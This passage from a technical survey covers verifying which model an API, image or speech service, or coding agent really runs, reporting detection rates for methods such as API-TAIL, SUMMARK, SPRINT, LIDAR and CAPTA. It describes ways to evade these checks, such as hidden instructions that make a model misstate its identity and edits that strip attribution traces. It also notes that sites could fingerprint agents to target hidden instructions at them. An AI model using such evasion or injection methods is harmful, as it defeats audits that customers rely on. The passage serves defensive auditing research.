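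One solution is a composite null hypothesis, which treats an endpoint as honest if any configuration on a permitted list could have produced its answers. Gao and colleagues' list had only two entries, for 32-bit and 16-bit weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) permits 16 to 19 configurations in each test. These cover several temperatures and cut-offs, a default system prompt, penalties for repetition, and weights rounded to as few as 4 bits.

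Simulated honest audits give a 95th percentile of the test statistic for each listed configuration, and the threshold is the highest of these. Each configuration then has a false reject rate of at most about 5%. But a single unusual configuration can raise the threshold for all the others and let more substitutes through.

### API-TAIL

Mei and colleagues reduce this loss by distinguishing a change of settings from partial substitution. A change of settings tends to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, while partial substitution adds a few answers that remain surprising at any temperature.

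The method first measures how surprising each answer is under the local copy. Let $s_t$ be the surprisal of the token at position $t$, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. Let $H_t$ be the average surprisal the copy would expect at that position and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. All three depend on the temperature $T$. The answer's score is

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\big(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

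For a genuine answer sampled at temperature $T$, this score should be roughly normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose that at every position the model chooses "red" with probability 0.7, "blue" with probability 0.299 and "green" with probability 0.001. The expected surprisal is 0.62 and the variance is 0.19. One "green" has a surprisal of 6.9, 6.3 more than expected. In a 30-token answer where the other tokens are about as surprising as expected, one "green" gives a score of 2.6 and two give 5.3. Common words like "blue" would have to appear far more often than usual to have the same effect.

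Next, the verifier aligns the temperature. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the answers' scores closest to zero. If an honest provider sampled at a higher temperature than expected, this removes most of the shift. A substitute also changes the fitted temperature, but only slightly. In one test with short answers, substituting 10% of requests raised it from 0.498 to 0.567.

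Finally, the verifier counts the answers whose scores are still above 3 and rejects the endpoint if there are too many. With 200 normally distributed scores, the expected count is 0.27. The actual limits were between 5 and 8, because some honest configurations produce more outliers than a normal distribution would. With a limit of 7, the verifier rejects the endpoint only if at least eight answers score above 3. If 20 of the 200 answers come from a substitute and only its answers score above 3, at least 40% of them must do so for the endpoint to be rejected.

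### API-TAIL's error rates

The tests covered two claimed models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, with 200 requests per audit. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and their requests specified a temperature of 0.5. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and used each provider's default sampling settings.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they considered honest. For Qwen, the highest false reject rate at any endpoint was 3.5% with short answers and 0.2% with long answers. For Gemma, it was 0.3% with short answers and 6.9% with long answers. They selected the endpoints using documentation and a check that each obeyed the temperature setting, so they had no independent proof of what the endpoints were running.

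The next table gives the share of dishonest endpoints rejected, for some of the substitutes tested:

| Claimed model | Answers | Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | Previous release, outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | Qwen3.8-Flash | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% |
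| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | Previous release, outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | Previous release, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

At 10% substitution, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations tested. This is a good result for 200 requests, which cost under 16 cents and took two to eight minutes of processor time. The method was least effective at detecting the previous release of the same model. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not improve detection of the version on the developer's own platform when answers were long. The same release was much easier to detect at another provider, so the test's power depends on where the substitute is hosted as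 well as which model it is.

These mixtures were also simulated. The substitute's answers came from real endpoints, but the rest came from the local copy under default settings. The rates could differ if a real provider also served the claimed model under other settings.

Adapted versions of the rank test and the MMD test, run under the same composite null, detected no cases in which the claimed model's main substitute wrote 10% of the short answers. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' results, because they assumed that the decoding settings were known. Temperature alignment explains much of API-TAIL's advantage over the two tests. Without it, API-TAIL's detection rate at 10% substitution fell to zero in three of four cases and was largely unaffected only for Gemma with short answers.

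A local copy also helps because it gives the probability of every token, while some endpoints report probabilities for only the 20 most likely. When Mei and colleagues scored long Qwen answers using only the top 20, the detection rate fell from 69% to 8%, because the tokens that revealed the substitute were too unlikely to be included.

Choosing the permitted configurations is part of deciding what counts as the same system. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties off the list of permitted configurations, their test rejected the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits. Another Qwen endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL rejected it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though a default system prompt was on the list. The list also includes 4-bit weights, so a customer who paid for full precision cannot rely on this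 test to detect quantisation.

### Checking reasoning summaries

Many commercial services keep their models' weights private and show only a short summary of the reasoning with each answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a way to verify such services with the provider's cooperation. (They are not the team that audited the unofficial resellers.) Their system, SUMMARK, marks the summaries so that a trusted auditor can recognise which model wrote them.

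Before deployment, the provider gives the auditor access to each model it wants to enrol. The auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary as that model's marked words, then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. The provider must switch on the adapter whenever the model writes a summary. The provider must not be able to copy the adapter or see the key, but the system doesn't include a way to prevent this.

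To check a summary $s$ of $T$ tokens, the auditor counts how many are on the claimed model's list and compares the count $C_m(s)$ with the usual mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length:

$$Z_m(s)=\frac{C_m(s)-\mu_m(T)}{\sigma_m(T)}$$

If genuine summaries of 100 tokens contain 50 marked words on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a summary with 35 marked words scores −3. The auditor rejects summaries that score below a threshold, which is set so that about 1% of genuine summaries fall below it. This check requires only the summary, the claimed name and the secret key.

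SUMMARK is not a few-shot method in the usual sense, because enrolling another model requires training an adapter, which took 5,000 examples in the main experiment. But the auditor can judge each summary separately, so summaries from the genuine model do not dilute the evidence of partial substitution. If 20 of 200 summaries came from a substitute and the test rejected nearly all of those 20, the auditor would see about 20 correct rejections and two false ones.

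The main experiment enrolled three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, all with seven billion parameters or fewer. At a 1% false reject rate, the average detection rate was 99.9% for summaries of mathematics problems, 100% for code and 97.5% for general questions. The lowest rate was 87.4%, when a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters replaced one with seven billion. The best ordinary text classifier averaged 86.8% on mathematics. The adapters had little effect on the accuracy of the models' answers.

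Detection was less reliable with more enrolled models and only 1,000 training examples for each. On mathematics, it fell from 99.9% with four models to 74.6% with eight, and was 81.9% with twelve. An unmarked text classifier achieved 75.2% with twelve models, so the advantage had shrunk to 6.7 percentage points.

The results are more encouraging for models left out of the adapters' training. SUMMARK trains each adapter to favour its own marked words over those of rival models. When Zhang and colleagues left a substitute out of those rivals, the auditor still rejected at least 99.2% of the substitute's summaries. This suggests the auditor does not need to anticipate every substitute, although the test covered only two left-out models.

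Thresholds carried over fairly well from mathematics to other subjects, but the false reject rate reached 2.5% for some pairs of models on general questions. Deleting words or rearranging sentences barely affected detection. Bilingual rewriting reduced the average detection rate to 79% and the lowest to 57%. A provider can also train a substitute on marked summaries from the claimed model. For most pairs of models, the substitute's summaries rarely passed, but 63% passed in the worst case.

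By default, the marks identify only a model's family and size. Zhang and colleagues added a training objective to make them sensitive to quantisation. With this addition, the method detected at least 91.6% of summaries from 8-bit and 4-bit copies of three of the four models, but as few as 3.6% of those from copies of the smallest Qwen model.

Even a genuine mark proves only which model wrote the summary. If the service generates summaries and answers separately, a provider can use the claimed model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer. To rule this out, the auditor needs a technical link between the summary and the answer, or evidence from inside the provider's systems.

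## Verifying image and speech generators

A verifier can enrol a new image or speech generator from about ten samples, while a language-model reference can take hundreds of answers or more (Bruckner's uses 1,200 and a DistDNA checkpoint uses 640). Fewer samples are enough because one image or recording holds far more evidence than one short answer. The generator computes every pixel or sound value, and the way it does so leaves faint statistical regularities throughout the output.

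These regularities depend little on what the picture shows or the voice says, so the references and the probe don't need to come from the same prompts. In *Advancing Zero-Shot Open-Set Speech Deepfake Source Tracing*, Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2025) found no notable difference between enrolling speech generators with recordings of the same sentences and with recordings of different ones. An encoder trained to detect these regularities in some generators can also be applied to others, but less accurately.

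### What the trace looks like

In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small network to identify which generator produced a 64-by-64-pixel patch of an image. When its scores were averaged over all the patches in an image, the network identified the correct generator 98.9% of the time, although all 25 generators had worked from the same captions. With a single patch, which is 0.4% of a typical image in the collection, it was correct 91.9% of the time.

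The network relied mostly on fine detail. When Livne and colleagues filtered out the coarser half of each image's detail, accuracy was still 46.1%, but it fell to 13.8% when they filtered out the finer half (guessing would score 4%). They also added the fine detail of one generator's image to a real photograph, to a flat grey field and to another generator's image. As they strengthened the added detail, the network named its source generator more often. The effect weakened but persisted when they cut the detail into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and shuffled them, so the trace is mostly a local texture. Because the trace can be moved from one image to another, a matching trace doesn't prove where an image came from.

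Compression and blurring remove fine detail, which matters less to a verifier that receives files directly from an endpoint than to someone who finds an image online. Livne and colleagues trained a second version on compressed, blurred and resized copies, and it learned to use coarser detail. It still scored 83.3% without the finer half of the detail, and its accuracy on clean images was 98.0%, slightly below the first version's. Coarse traces may also arise in diffusion models, which learn to build images by reversing the gradual addition of noise. *Proto-LeakNet* (Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato, 2026) uses residues of low-frequency information that survive the added noise.

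It is still unclear how much of a trace comes from the model's weights and how much from its settings, such as the number of noise-removal steps. The collection included only one configuration of each of its 25 generators, so the results do not show whether an honest provider that changed its settings would still pass verification.

### Prototypes and Siamese scoring

The simplest way to enrol a generator is to store a prototype, the average of a few embeddings. (An embedding is the vector that the encoder produces from one sample.) For $K$ reference samples $x_1$ to $x_K$ and an encoder $f$, the prototype is

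$$c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_k)$$

Suppose three reference images have the embeddings (1.0, 0.3), (0.8, −0.2) and (0.9, −0.1). Their prototype is the average, (0.9, 0). If the second number mainly reflects what each picture shows, averaging has cancelled it and kept what the images share. The verifier then compares the probe with the prototype, as LLMmap does with its templates, and enrolling another generator takes only one more average. In Proto-LeakNet, however, the network learns the prototypes as parameters during training, so a method described as using prototypes may not be able to enrol new sources this easily.

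Siamese scoring replaces the fixed comparison with a learned one. Two samples pass through identical copies of a network that, like LLMmap's encoder, is trained by contrastive learning. The score is the similarity of the two outputs. The network can learn to give more weight to features that distinguish sources, but those features may distinguish only the sources in its training data.

A verifier's definition of "same source" depends on its training pairs. *BOSC* (Wang, Tondi and Barni, 2024) describes a Siamese system that decides whether two images come from the same generative architecture. Two models with the same architecture but different training data would count as a match, so acceptance would not confirm a particular checkpoint.

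### Ten images per generator

*Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* by Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) is the most direct test of few-shot enrolment for images. They collected 1.17 million training images from 45 generators and divided the generators into three groups of 15. They trained an encoder on two groups, tested it on the third, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once.

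Their encoder, OmniDFA, uses two views of each image: the whole image shrunk to a standard size, and a full-resolution crop that preserves the fine texture shrinking would destroy. A network combines the two views into an embedding of 128 numbers. The training is again contrastive.

To enrol a generator from the third group, OmniDFA only averages the embeddings of ten of its images. It then assigns each test image to the nearest prototype:

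| Enrolled generators | OmniDFA | Best earlier method | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.3% | 73.3% | 20% |
| 15 | 53.5% | 52.3% | 6.7% |

The encoder therefore learned something that carries over to new generators, but the results are far below the 98.9% that Livne and colleagues achieved with hundreds of training images per generator. With 15 enrolled, accuracy ranged from 44% to 60% depending on which group of generators was tested. The best earlier method, FSD, also classifies images by their nearest prototype and scored slightly higher than OmniDFA on one of the three groups, so the new encoder's advantage is small.

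A verifier that accepted a claim only when the claimed generator was the nearest would wrongly reject about 25% of genuine images with five generators enrolled and about 46% with fifteen. These figures are for single images. A verifier that can request many images from one endpoint could combine them, but Wu and colleagues did not test how much this would help. Accuracy rose quickly as the number of reference images increased to ten per generator, and more slowly from ten to 200.

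Wu and colleagues call their task open-set because the encoder never saw the test generators in training. But every test image came from an enrolled generator, so in this report's terms the test was closed-set and did not measure rejection of unenrolled generators. They also left out fine-tuned variants (existing models trained a little further) to focus on differences between architectures, although a dishonest provider has no reason to avoid such variants.

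Livne and colleagues enrolled generators differently, by keeping their encoder fixed and fitting a new final layer to a few labelled images from each of nine generators. Fitting the layer took under four seconds. Accuracy was 48–52% with one image per generator, depending on the encoder's training set, and 72% with ten. The best earlier result with ten images was 54%. Most of the confusion was among Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, which share the same backbone.

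Fitting a final layer takes little compute, but it changes the decision rule for every generator. When Livne and colleagues extended a 17-generator classifier to 27 in this way, using hundreds of images from each, accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. The verifier would therefore have to remeasure its error rates after each enrolment.

### Tracing synthetic speech

Many speech generators have two main parts. An acoustic model produces a description of the sound, and a vocoder turns it into a waveform. Chhibber and colleagues used a collection of 13 systems built from eight acoustic models and six vocoders. They trained an encoder on three of these systems and six from an older collection, enrolled five others, and used the remaining five as unenrolled impostors. No speaker appeared in more than one of these sets.

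Each enrolled system's reference was the average embedding of its enrolled utterances, which ranged in number from one to all those available. Averages of ten or more utterances formed a compact cluster for each system, but single utterances did not. Error rates kept falling as the number of enrolled utterances grew.

With every enrolment utterance in use, they compared four ways of scoring a probe. The genuine probes were the same in both columns of results, which give equal error rates:

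| Scorer | Systems used to train the scorer | Impostors from other enrolled systems | Impostors from unenrolled systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | None | 29.9% | 16.4% |
| Siamese network | The encoder's nine | 42.2% | 42.7% |
| Siamese network | The five enrolled | 17.7% | 23.5% |
| Small classifier | The five enrolled | 13.1% | 21.6% |

Training on the enrolled systems more than halved the error rate when the impostor was another enrolled system. But plain cosine similarity did better than either trained scorer when the impostor was a system the verifier had never enrolled.

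The classifier's output format is probably part of the reason. The classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the five enrolled systems, so one of them can score highly just because an unfamiliar voice resembles the other four even less. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Siamese network has no such constraint and showed the same reversal. Both scorers had learned to separate five particular systems, and the features that separate those five may not distinguish a sixth from them.

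The Siamese network trained on other systems did only a little better than guessing, which would give an equal error rate of 50%. Chhibber and colleagues suggest it may need more pairs of recordings. But it already had 50,000 pairs from only nine systems, so adding systems might help more.

Chhibber and colleagues call cosine scoring "zero-shot" because nothing is trained on the enrolled systems, but it still compares the probe with enrolled samples. Of the four methods, it is the closest to few-shot verification as this report uses the term. The two scorers they call "few-shot" were trained on the entire enrolment set, which is much larger than a handful of samples.

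If impostors are likely to come from unenrolled systems, these results favour cosine similarity, which also needs no refitting. An equal error rate of 16.4% still means about one wrong verdict in six. That rate was measured on five unenrolled systems from the same collection as the enrolled ones, so it could be quite different for a new commercial voice generator.

Narrower claims about which vocoder or acoustic model produced the speech were harder to check. With unenrolled impostors, cosine scoring had an equal error rate of 21.0% for the vocoder and 33.1% for the acoustic model.

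### Fine-tuned variants and inherited traces

Livne and colleagues tested rejection using 27 image generators. They trained their network on 17 and treated the other ten as unenrolled, repeating the experiment with five random splits. The network rejected an image if its confidence in the most likely generator was below a threshold, which they set so that the network would accept 95% of images from the 17 training generators.

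The AUC for separating enrolled from unenrolled generators looks strong, at 0.896 on average. At the chosen threshold, however, the rejection rate varied enormously between generators:

| Unenrolled generator | Images rejected |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| SDXL | 41% |
| Four fine-tuned variants of SDXL | 8–37% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
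| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

The network rejected about 52% of images from unenrolled generators and attributed the other 48% to enrolled ones, averaged over all ten unenrolled generators in all five divisions. DistDNA's gate, which also had a target of accepting 95% of enrolled probes, had a similar false accept rate for language models. As in that audit, fewer impostors would pass under any one claimed name.

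The variants of SDXL, an open image model, are hard to reject because they inherit its trace. Fine-tuning changes the weights only somewhat, and the variants often keep the same autoencoder, the component that turns the model's internal representation into pixels. The network's features show this inheritance. When Livne and colleagues grouped the 27 generators by the similarity of their average features, the five SDXL models formed a tight cluster, and HiDream was grouped with the Flux models, whose autoencoder it reuses.

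The variants are not identical, however. About ten of the 25 generators in the other collection share a single SDXL autoencoder, and the network still achieved 98.9% accuracy on that collection because it had trained on images from all of them. The pixels can therefore contain a difference between siblings that the verifier may not detect until it has examples of both. For an image service that promises SDXL, the verifier should enrol the popular variants too, even if the aim is only to confirm the original.

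Inheritance does not explain every failure. Midjourney 6 passed almost every time while Midjourney 7 was enrolled, which is consistent with inheritance. But the network also confidently attributed images from DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 to enrolled generators, and neither model is known to be a variant of one. A model from an unrelated developer may therefore still be hard to reject.

### SPRINT and secret-keyed attribution

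Anyone can reproduce all the tests above and find out what they measure, so a provider could adjust its images until they pass. In *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez publish their method but keep secret a key that determines what the verifier checks in each image.

To enrol a generator, the verifier uses the key and the generator's name to choose 32 positions among the 196,608 colour values of a 256-by-256-pixel image. It then trains a network on fresh images from the generator to predict the values at these positions. The network receives the whole image but must compress it to 512 numbers before predicting, so it cannot just copy the values. It has to learn how the pixels in that generator's images relate to one another, and its predictions are worse for images from other sources.

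To check an image $x$ against a claimed generator, the verifier uses only that generator's network and positions. The score is the average squared error of the predictions:

$$e(x)=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\big(\hat x_i-x_i\big)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the actual value at the $i$-th secret position and $\hat x_i$ is the prediction. The verifier accepts the claim if the error is below a threshold, which it sets from genuine images alone.

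Yao and Juarez tested this check on six closely related versions of StyleGAN2, a generator of face images. The versions differed only in the amount of training data and in how the developers altered the training images to add variety. With each version enrolled alone, the check accepted 95.0% of that version's images and 2.2% of images from the other five on average. At a threshold that accepted 99.0% of the enrolled version's images, the false accept rate was 3.4%. Most errors involved a few pairs of versions, such as two that differed mainly in the size of the training set.

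These error rates are much lower than those in the other rejection tests in this section, even though the impostors were close relatives of the claimed model. But SPRINT needs more than a handful of samples for enrolment. The verifier must be able to generate a supply of new images from the authorised model and train a separate network for each authorised model.

To measure resistance to tampering, Yao and Juarez compared SPRINT with seven public tests on the task of picking one source from a list. A removal succeeded if an altered image was no longer attributed to its true source, and a forgery succeeded if it was attributed to a source the attacker had chosen. The attackers knew everything about the public tests. They also knew how SPRINT works, but not its key. The table includes SPRINT, the most accurate public test and the one that best resisted tampering on the 12 varied generators:

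| Sources | Test | Accuracy on unaltered images | Successful removals | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 varied generators | SPRINT | 99.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 12 varied generators | Public neural classifier | 98.4% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 12 varied generators | Public frequency test | 85.1% | 31.6% | 3.1% |
| 6 StyleGAN2 versions | SPRINT | 98.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 6 StyleGAN2 versions | Public neural classifier | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
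| 6 StyleGAN2 versions | Public frequency test | 78.3% | 54.5% | 15.3% |

The public classifier was almost as accurate as SPRINT but failed completely under attack, so accuracy on unaltered images is a poor guide to resistance. The attackers had more information about the public tests than about SPRINT, an advantage that a secret key is meant to remove. Yao and Juarez also ran a more even comparison, in which the attackers had only example images and no knowledge of any test. In that comparison, removals on the 12 varied generators succeeded 1.0% of the time against SPRINT, 89.8% against the neural classifier and 2.9% against the most resistant public test, which was only 64.2% accurate on unaltered images.

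SPRINT's protection depends on keeping the key secret. Successful removals rose only to 1.2% when attackers learned eight of the 32 positions, but they reached 16.4% with 16 positions and 68.9% with all 32. Hiding part of an existing public test was much less effective. When Yao and Juarez hid about half of the features in one such test, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.6% to 77.1%, and 76% of removal attempts still succeeded.

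The attackers in these experiments never submitted altered images to SPRINT to see its verdicts. A provider that could do so repeatedly might learn something about the hidden positions, even if the key never leaked. Yao and Juarez also attacked only the version that picks the source from a list. To test the version that checks a single claimed source, they used unaltered images from other StyleGAN2 versions as substitutes. That version's 2.2% false accept rate is therefore evidence only about providers that swap models without altering the images, and only for face images. The rate for a provider that also alters its images to pass the check is unknown.

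## Verifying the model inside an agent

In an agent, the verifier reaches the model through a harness, which adds its own instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results to whatever the verifier asks. The harness's log also mixes the model's output with the harness's own messages. References collected by querying the model directly may therefore not match the text the verifier gets from the agent.

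The harness also records the model's actions, which a verifier can compare. Wang and colleagues asked several models to repair the same small function through one coding agent. DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 explained its steps along the way, looked up where the function was used and ran the tests. These are single runs chosen as illustrations, but they show how models can take different steps even if they arrive at the same repair.

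How much of this record a verifier can see depends on where the harness runs. A developer who runs it on their own computer sees every command and file change, while the operator of a website the agent visits sees only what it does there.

### LIDAR's six coding tasks

LIDAR, Wang and colleagues' method, is meant for developers who run the harness themselves and buy access to the model from a remote service. The service may swap the model, add hidden instructions or rewrite replies. But it can't alter the developer's computer, so the verifier can trust the record of which commands ran and what they returned.

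The verifier gives the agent three pairs of small coding tasks. The two versions of each task ask for the same code but differ in one condition:

| Pair | Task | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Fix a function that mishandles blank text | No mention of testing | The agent must run the tests and report the result |
| Recover | Run the tests, fix a function that checks for even numbers, and confirm that the tests pass | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with an error marked as temporary |
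| Resolve | Make a function trim usernames and put them in lower case, without editing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test requires the original capitals |

LIDAR keeps the results of both versions instead of just the difference between them. A model that always runs the tests and a model that never does would both show a difference of zero.

The six runs each start in a fresh session and together make one sample. LIDAR turns each sample into 272 numbers, called features. Of these, 144 describe individual runs, for example whether the agent tested its code after the last edit or retried a failed command without looking for the cause. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations, across the six runs, of measures such as how often the agent repeated a step. LIDAR leaves out model names and response times. It also translates each harness's log into a common set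 of actions, so a shell command can count as reading, editing or testing, depending on what it did.

With all 272 features, LIDAR identified the right model 95.14% of the time, averaged over two harnesses. Both groups of features help, since accuracy was 93.47% with only the summaries and 87.08% with only the features of individual runs. Dropping the Resolve pair reduced accuracy by 6.94 percentage points, about twice as much as dropping either of the other pairs.

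### From six runs to a verdict

LIDAR rescales the features and measures the distance from a probe $x$ to each enrolled sample. For sample $i$ of model $c$, the squared distance is

$$d_{ci}^2=(x-m_{ci})^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-m_{ci}),\qquad m_{ci}=\mu_c+\lambda\,(x_{ci}-\mu_c)$$

Here $x_{ci}$ is the enrolled sample and $\mu_c$ is the average of all the model's samples. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.25, which moves each sample three-quarters of the way towards the average to limit the influence of unusual samples. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature varies between samples from the same model, and how the features vary together.

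Suppose the number of test runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 between samples from one model, the number of file reads has a standard deviation of 3, and the two are unrelated. A probe with two more test runs and three more file reads than a reference is four standard deviations away in test runs and one in file reads, so the squared distance is 4² + 1² = 17. The extra test runs account for 16 of the 17 because they are much more unusual than the extra file reads.

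LIDAR treats each adjusted sample as the centre of a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. A model's score is high if the probe lies close to one or more of its centres:

$$s_c=\log\Big(\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i} e^{-d_{ci}^2/(2t)}\Big)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of enrolled samples and $t$, set to 4, controls how quickly the score falls with distance. Keeping several centres per model adds little. A standard linear classifier with one centre per model reached 94.58%, compared with LIDAR's 95.14%.

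The model with the highest score is the candidate, and a rejection gate determines whether the match is good enough to accept. The gate's decision depends on how strong the match is, how much stronger it is than the other models' matches, and how close the probe is to the references. DistDNA trained its gate on enrolled models treated as if they were outside the reference set, while LIDAR also used four models that were actually outside it.

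If the gate accepts the match, LIDAR reports that the evidence supports the claim when the candidate is a model the claim allows, and contradicts it otherwise. If the gate rejects the match, LIDAR returns "unknown". Either an unenrolled substitute or an unusual run of the genuine model could cause this verdict.

### LIDAR's error rates

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in three open-source harnesses. They enrolled each model separately in each harness with fifteen samples. For the open-set test, they enrolled only 16 models, used four others to develop the gate and kept the last four as unenrolled impostors.

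| | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed set: right model named | 91.39% | 98.89% | 96.30% |
| Closed set: best earlier method | 77.08% | 81.25% | 66.67% |
| Open set: enrolled probes accepted under the right name | 75.83% | 70.83% | 72.96% |
| Open set: unenrolled probes accepted under any name | 15.00% | 11.67% | 12.33% |

The best earlier method in each harness was Gao and colleagues' MMD test, adapted to pick the nearest model. LLMmap identified the right model only 45–57% of the time. Wang and colleagues chose LIDAR's features and settings using OpenCode and OpenHands, then applied them unchanged to mini-swe-agent, so LIDAR's 96.30% result there does not come from tuning to that harness.

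With nine enrolled samples per model, the average over OpenCode and OpenHands was 93.99%, close to the 95.14% with fifteen. Each sample takes six coding runs, so even nine samples require the verifier to run the agent 54 times for every model and harness.

LIDAR named at least 91% of probes correctly in the closed set, but in the open set, where it could reject a match, it accepted only 71–76% of genuine probes under the right name. An honest service would therefore fail to get a "supports" verdict about a quarter of the time, and some of those failures could be "contradicts" verdicts. DistDNA's gate performed similarly at its strictest setting, although the two tests used different models.

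The false accept rate is also very uncertain because there were only four impostor models. Each supplied 15 probes, for a total of 60, so the 15% rate in OpenCode represents nine false acceptances, all of which could have come from one model. The test was also demanding because each impostor belonged to a family with two enrolled models. As with DistDNA, fewer impostors would pass if each were checked against a single claimed name.

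A verifier can accept fewer impostors by rejecting more genuine probes. When Wang and colleagues used more of the calibration samples to fit the gate and fewer to set its threshold, LIDAR's false accept rate fell to 2.50%, but it accepted only 58.75% of enrolled probes under the right name.

The rescaling and the matrix $\Sigma$ depend on samples from all enrolled models, so updating them to enroll another model changes every model's scores. The gate and its threshold would then need refitting too. The verifier can reuse its stored samples from the other models, and the computation is light. Alternatively, it could keep the old rescaling and $\Sigma$ and add only the new model's centres. Wang and colleagues didn't test either option, so the error rates after an addition are unknown.

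### Manipulated replies

Wang and colleagues also tested two kinds of manipulation on six GLM and Qwen models. They first gave each model a hidden instruction to conceal or misstate its identity. LIDAR still identified every probe correctly in OpenCode, but its accuracy in mini-swe-agent fell from 97.22% to 91.67%.

They then edited the agent's final message, removing model names, adding a notice that withheld the model's identity and tidying the spacing. LIDAR's accuracy did not change in either harness. The accuracy of the MMD test, which compares text, fell from 83.33% to 16.67% in OpenCode, no better than guessing among six models. However, the edits left intact every command, file change and intermediate message, which make up most of LIDAR's evidence.

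Neither test involved an impostor trying to behave like the claimed model. Wang and colleagues say their results do not show that LIDAR would catch targeted imitation, or a service that recognises the audit tasks and sends only those to the genuine model. They also assume that one model handles all six runs, so LIDAR's accuracy is unknown for agents that send some steps to a cheaper model.

### Tool choices

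*AgentProv* audits services that offer models for agents, using a narrower signal, how often an agent calls each tool. Tool names are easier to tally than long answers, but the verifier must be able to send the agent requests and see which tools it calls.

### CAPTA's multiple-choice questions

A website usually has no such access to the agents that visit it. But *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) found that a site can identify an agent's model by asking a few multiple-choice questions in place of a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The paper treats this as a security threat, because a malicious site could choose hidden instructions that work on a particular model. The same questions could also help a verifier check an operator's claim.

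Asking for the model's name is still unreliable. Yan and colleagues asked 25 current models ten times each. Only 8% of the replies gave the exact name, and every reply from Claude Sonnet 5 gave the name GPT-5.

CAPTA's questions therefore test preferences. Four models all chose the lion in every trial when asked to name the most iconic animal of Africa. Their answers differed when the question was just "Choose one African animal". GPT-5.6 Luna always chose the giraffe, Kimi K2.6 always chose the lion, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose the elephant, and Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly chose the zebra.

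The list of options also matters. Asked to pick a shape for board-game tokens, the same four models always chose the meeple, a small wooden figure. After Yan and colleagues removed it, each model most often chose a different shape. They generated 275 questions, kept the 30 for which different models suggested the most varied options, and used another language model to decide which options to remove. This raised the average accuracy of identifying one of seven models from a single answer from 47.2% to 67.2%.

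To enrol a model, the verifier asks each question about 50 times and counts the answers. If the model chose option $o$ on $c$ of $T$ occasions and there were $J$ options, its estimated probability of choosing $o$ is

$$\hat P(o)=\frac{c+1}{T+J}$$

A model that chose "lion" all 50 times from six options has an estimated probability of 51/56, or 0.91, for "lion" and 1/56, or 0.018, for each of the others. Adding 1 to each option's count prevents a single unexpected answer from ruling the model out. For each model, CAPTA multiplies the probabilities of all the answers it receives, then names the model with the highest product.

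When Yan and colleagues queried the 25 models directly, ten questions were enough to identify the right one 99.0% of the time. Accuracy was lowest for Grok 4.5, at 93.4%, which CAPTA sometimes mistook for Grok 4.6. With 21 questions, accuracy was at least 99% for every model. For the 18 models that weren't used to design the questions, accuracy with ten questions averaged 98.8%.

Adding a new model requires only its own answer counts, and the other references stay the same. Enrolling it on all 30 questions takes 1,500 answers and costs between $4.50 and $16.90.

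### CAPTA inside agents

Yan and colleagues also tested seven of the models inside four widely used agents, with one set of references for all four. Average accuracy was 94.1% after ten answers and 99.7% after 30. After ten answers, accuracy dropped most for Claude Sonnet 5 in an agent called OpenClaw, to 67.1%, but it rose to 96.5% after 30. OpenClaw attaches a warning that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the model's choices.

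How the site asks the questions can matter even more than the agent. When Yan and colleagues put ten questions in a single request but compared the answers with references collected one question at a time, accuracy was 87.1%. It rose to 98.7% when they used references collected in the same ten-question format.

For the open-set test, they divided the 25 models at random into enrolled and unenrolled groups and used all 30 questions. The last three columns give the share of unenrolled probes that CAPTA rejected at different target false reject rates:

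| Enrolled models | Unenrolled models | 1% target | 5% target | 10% target |
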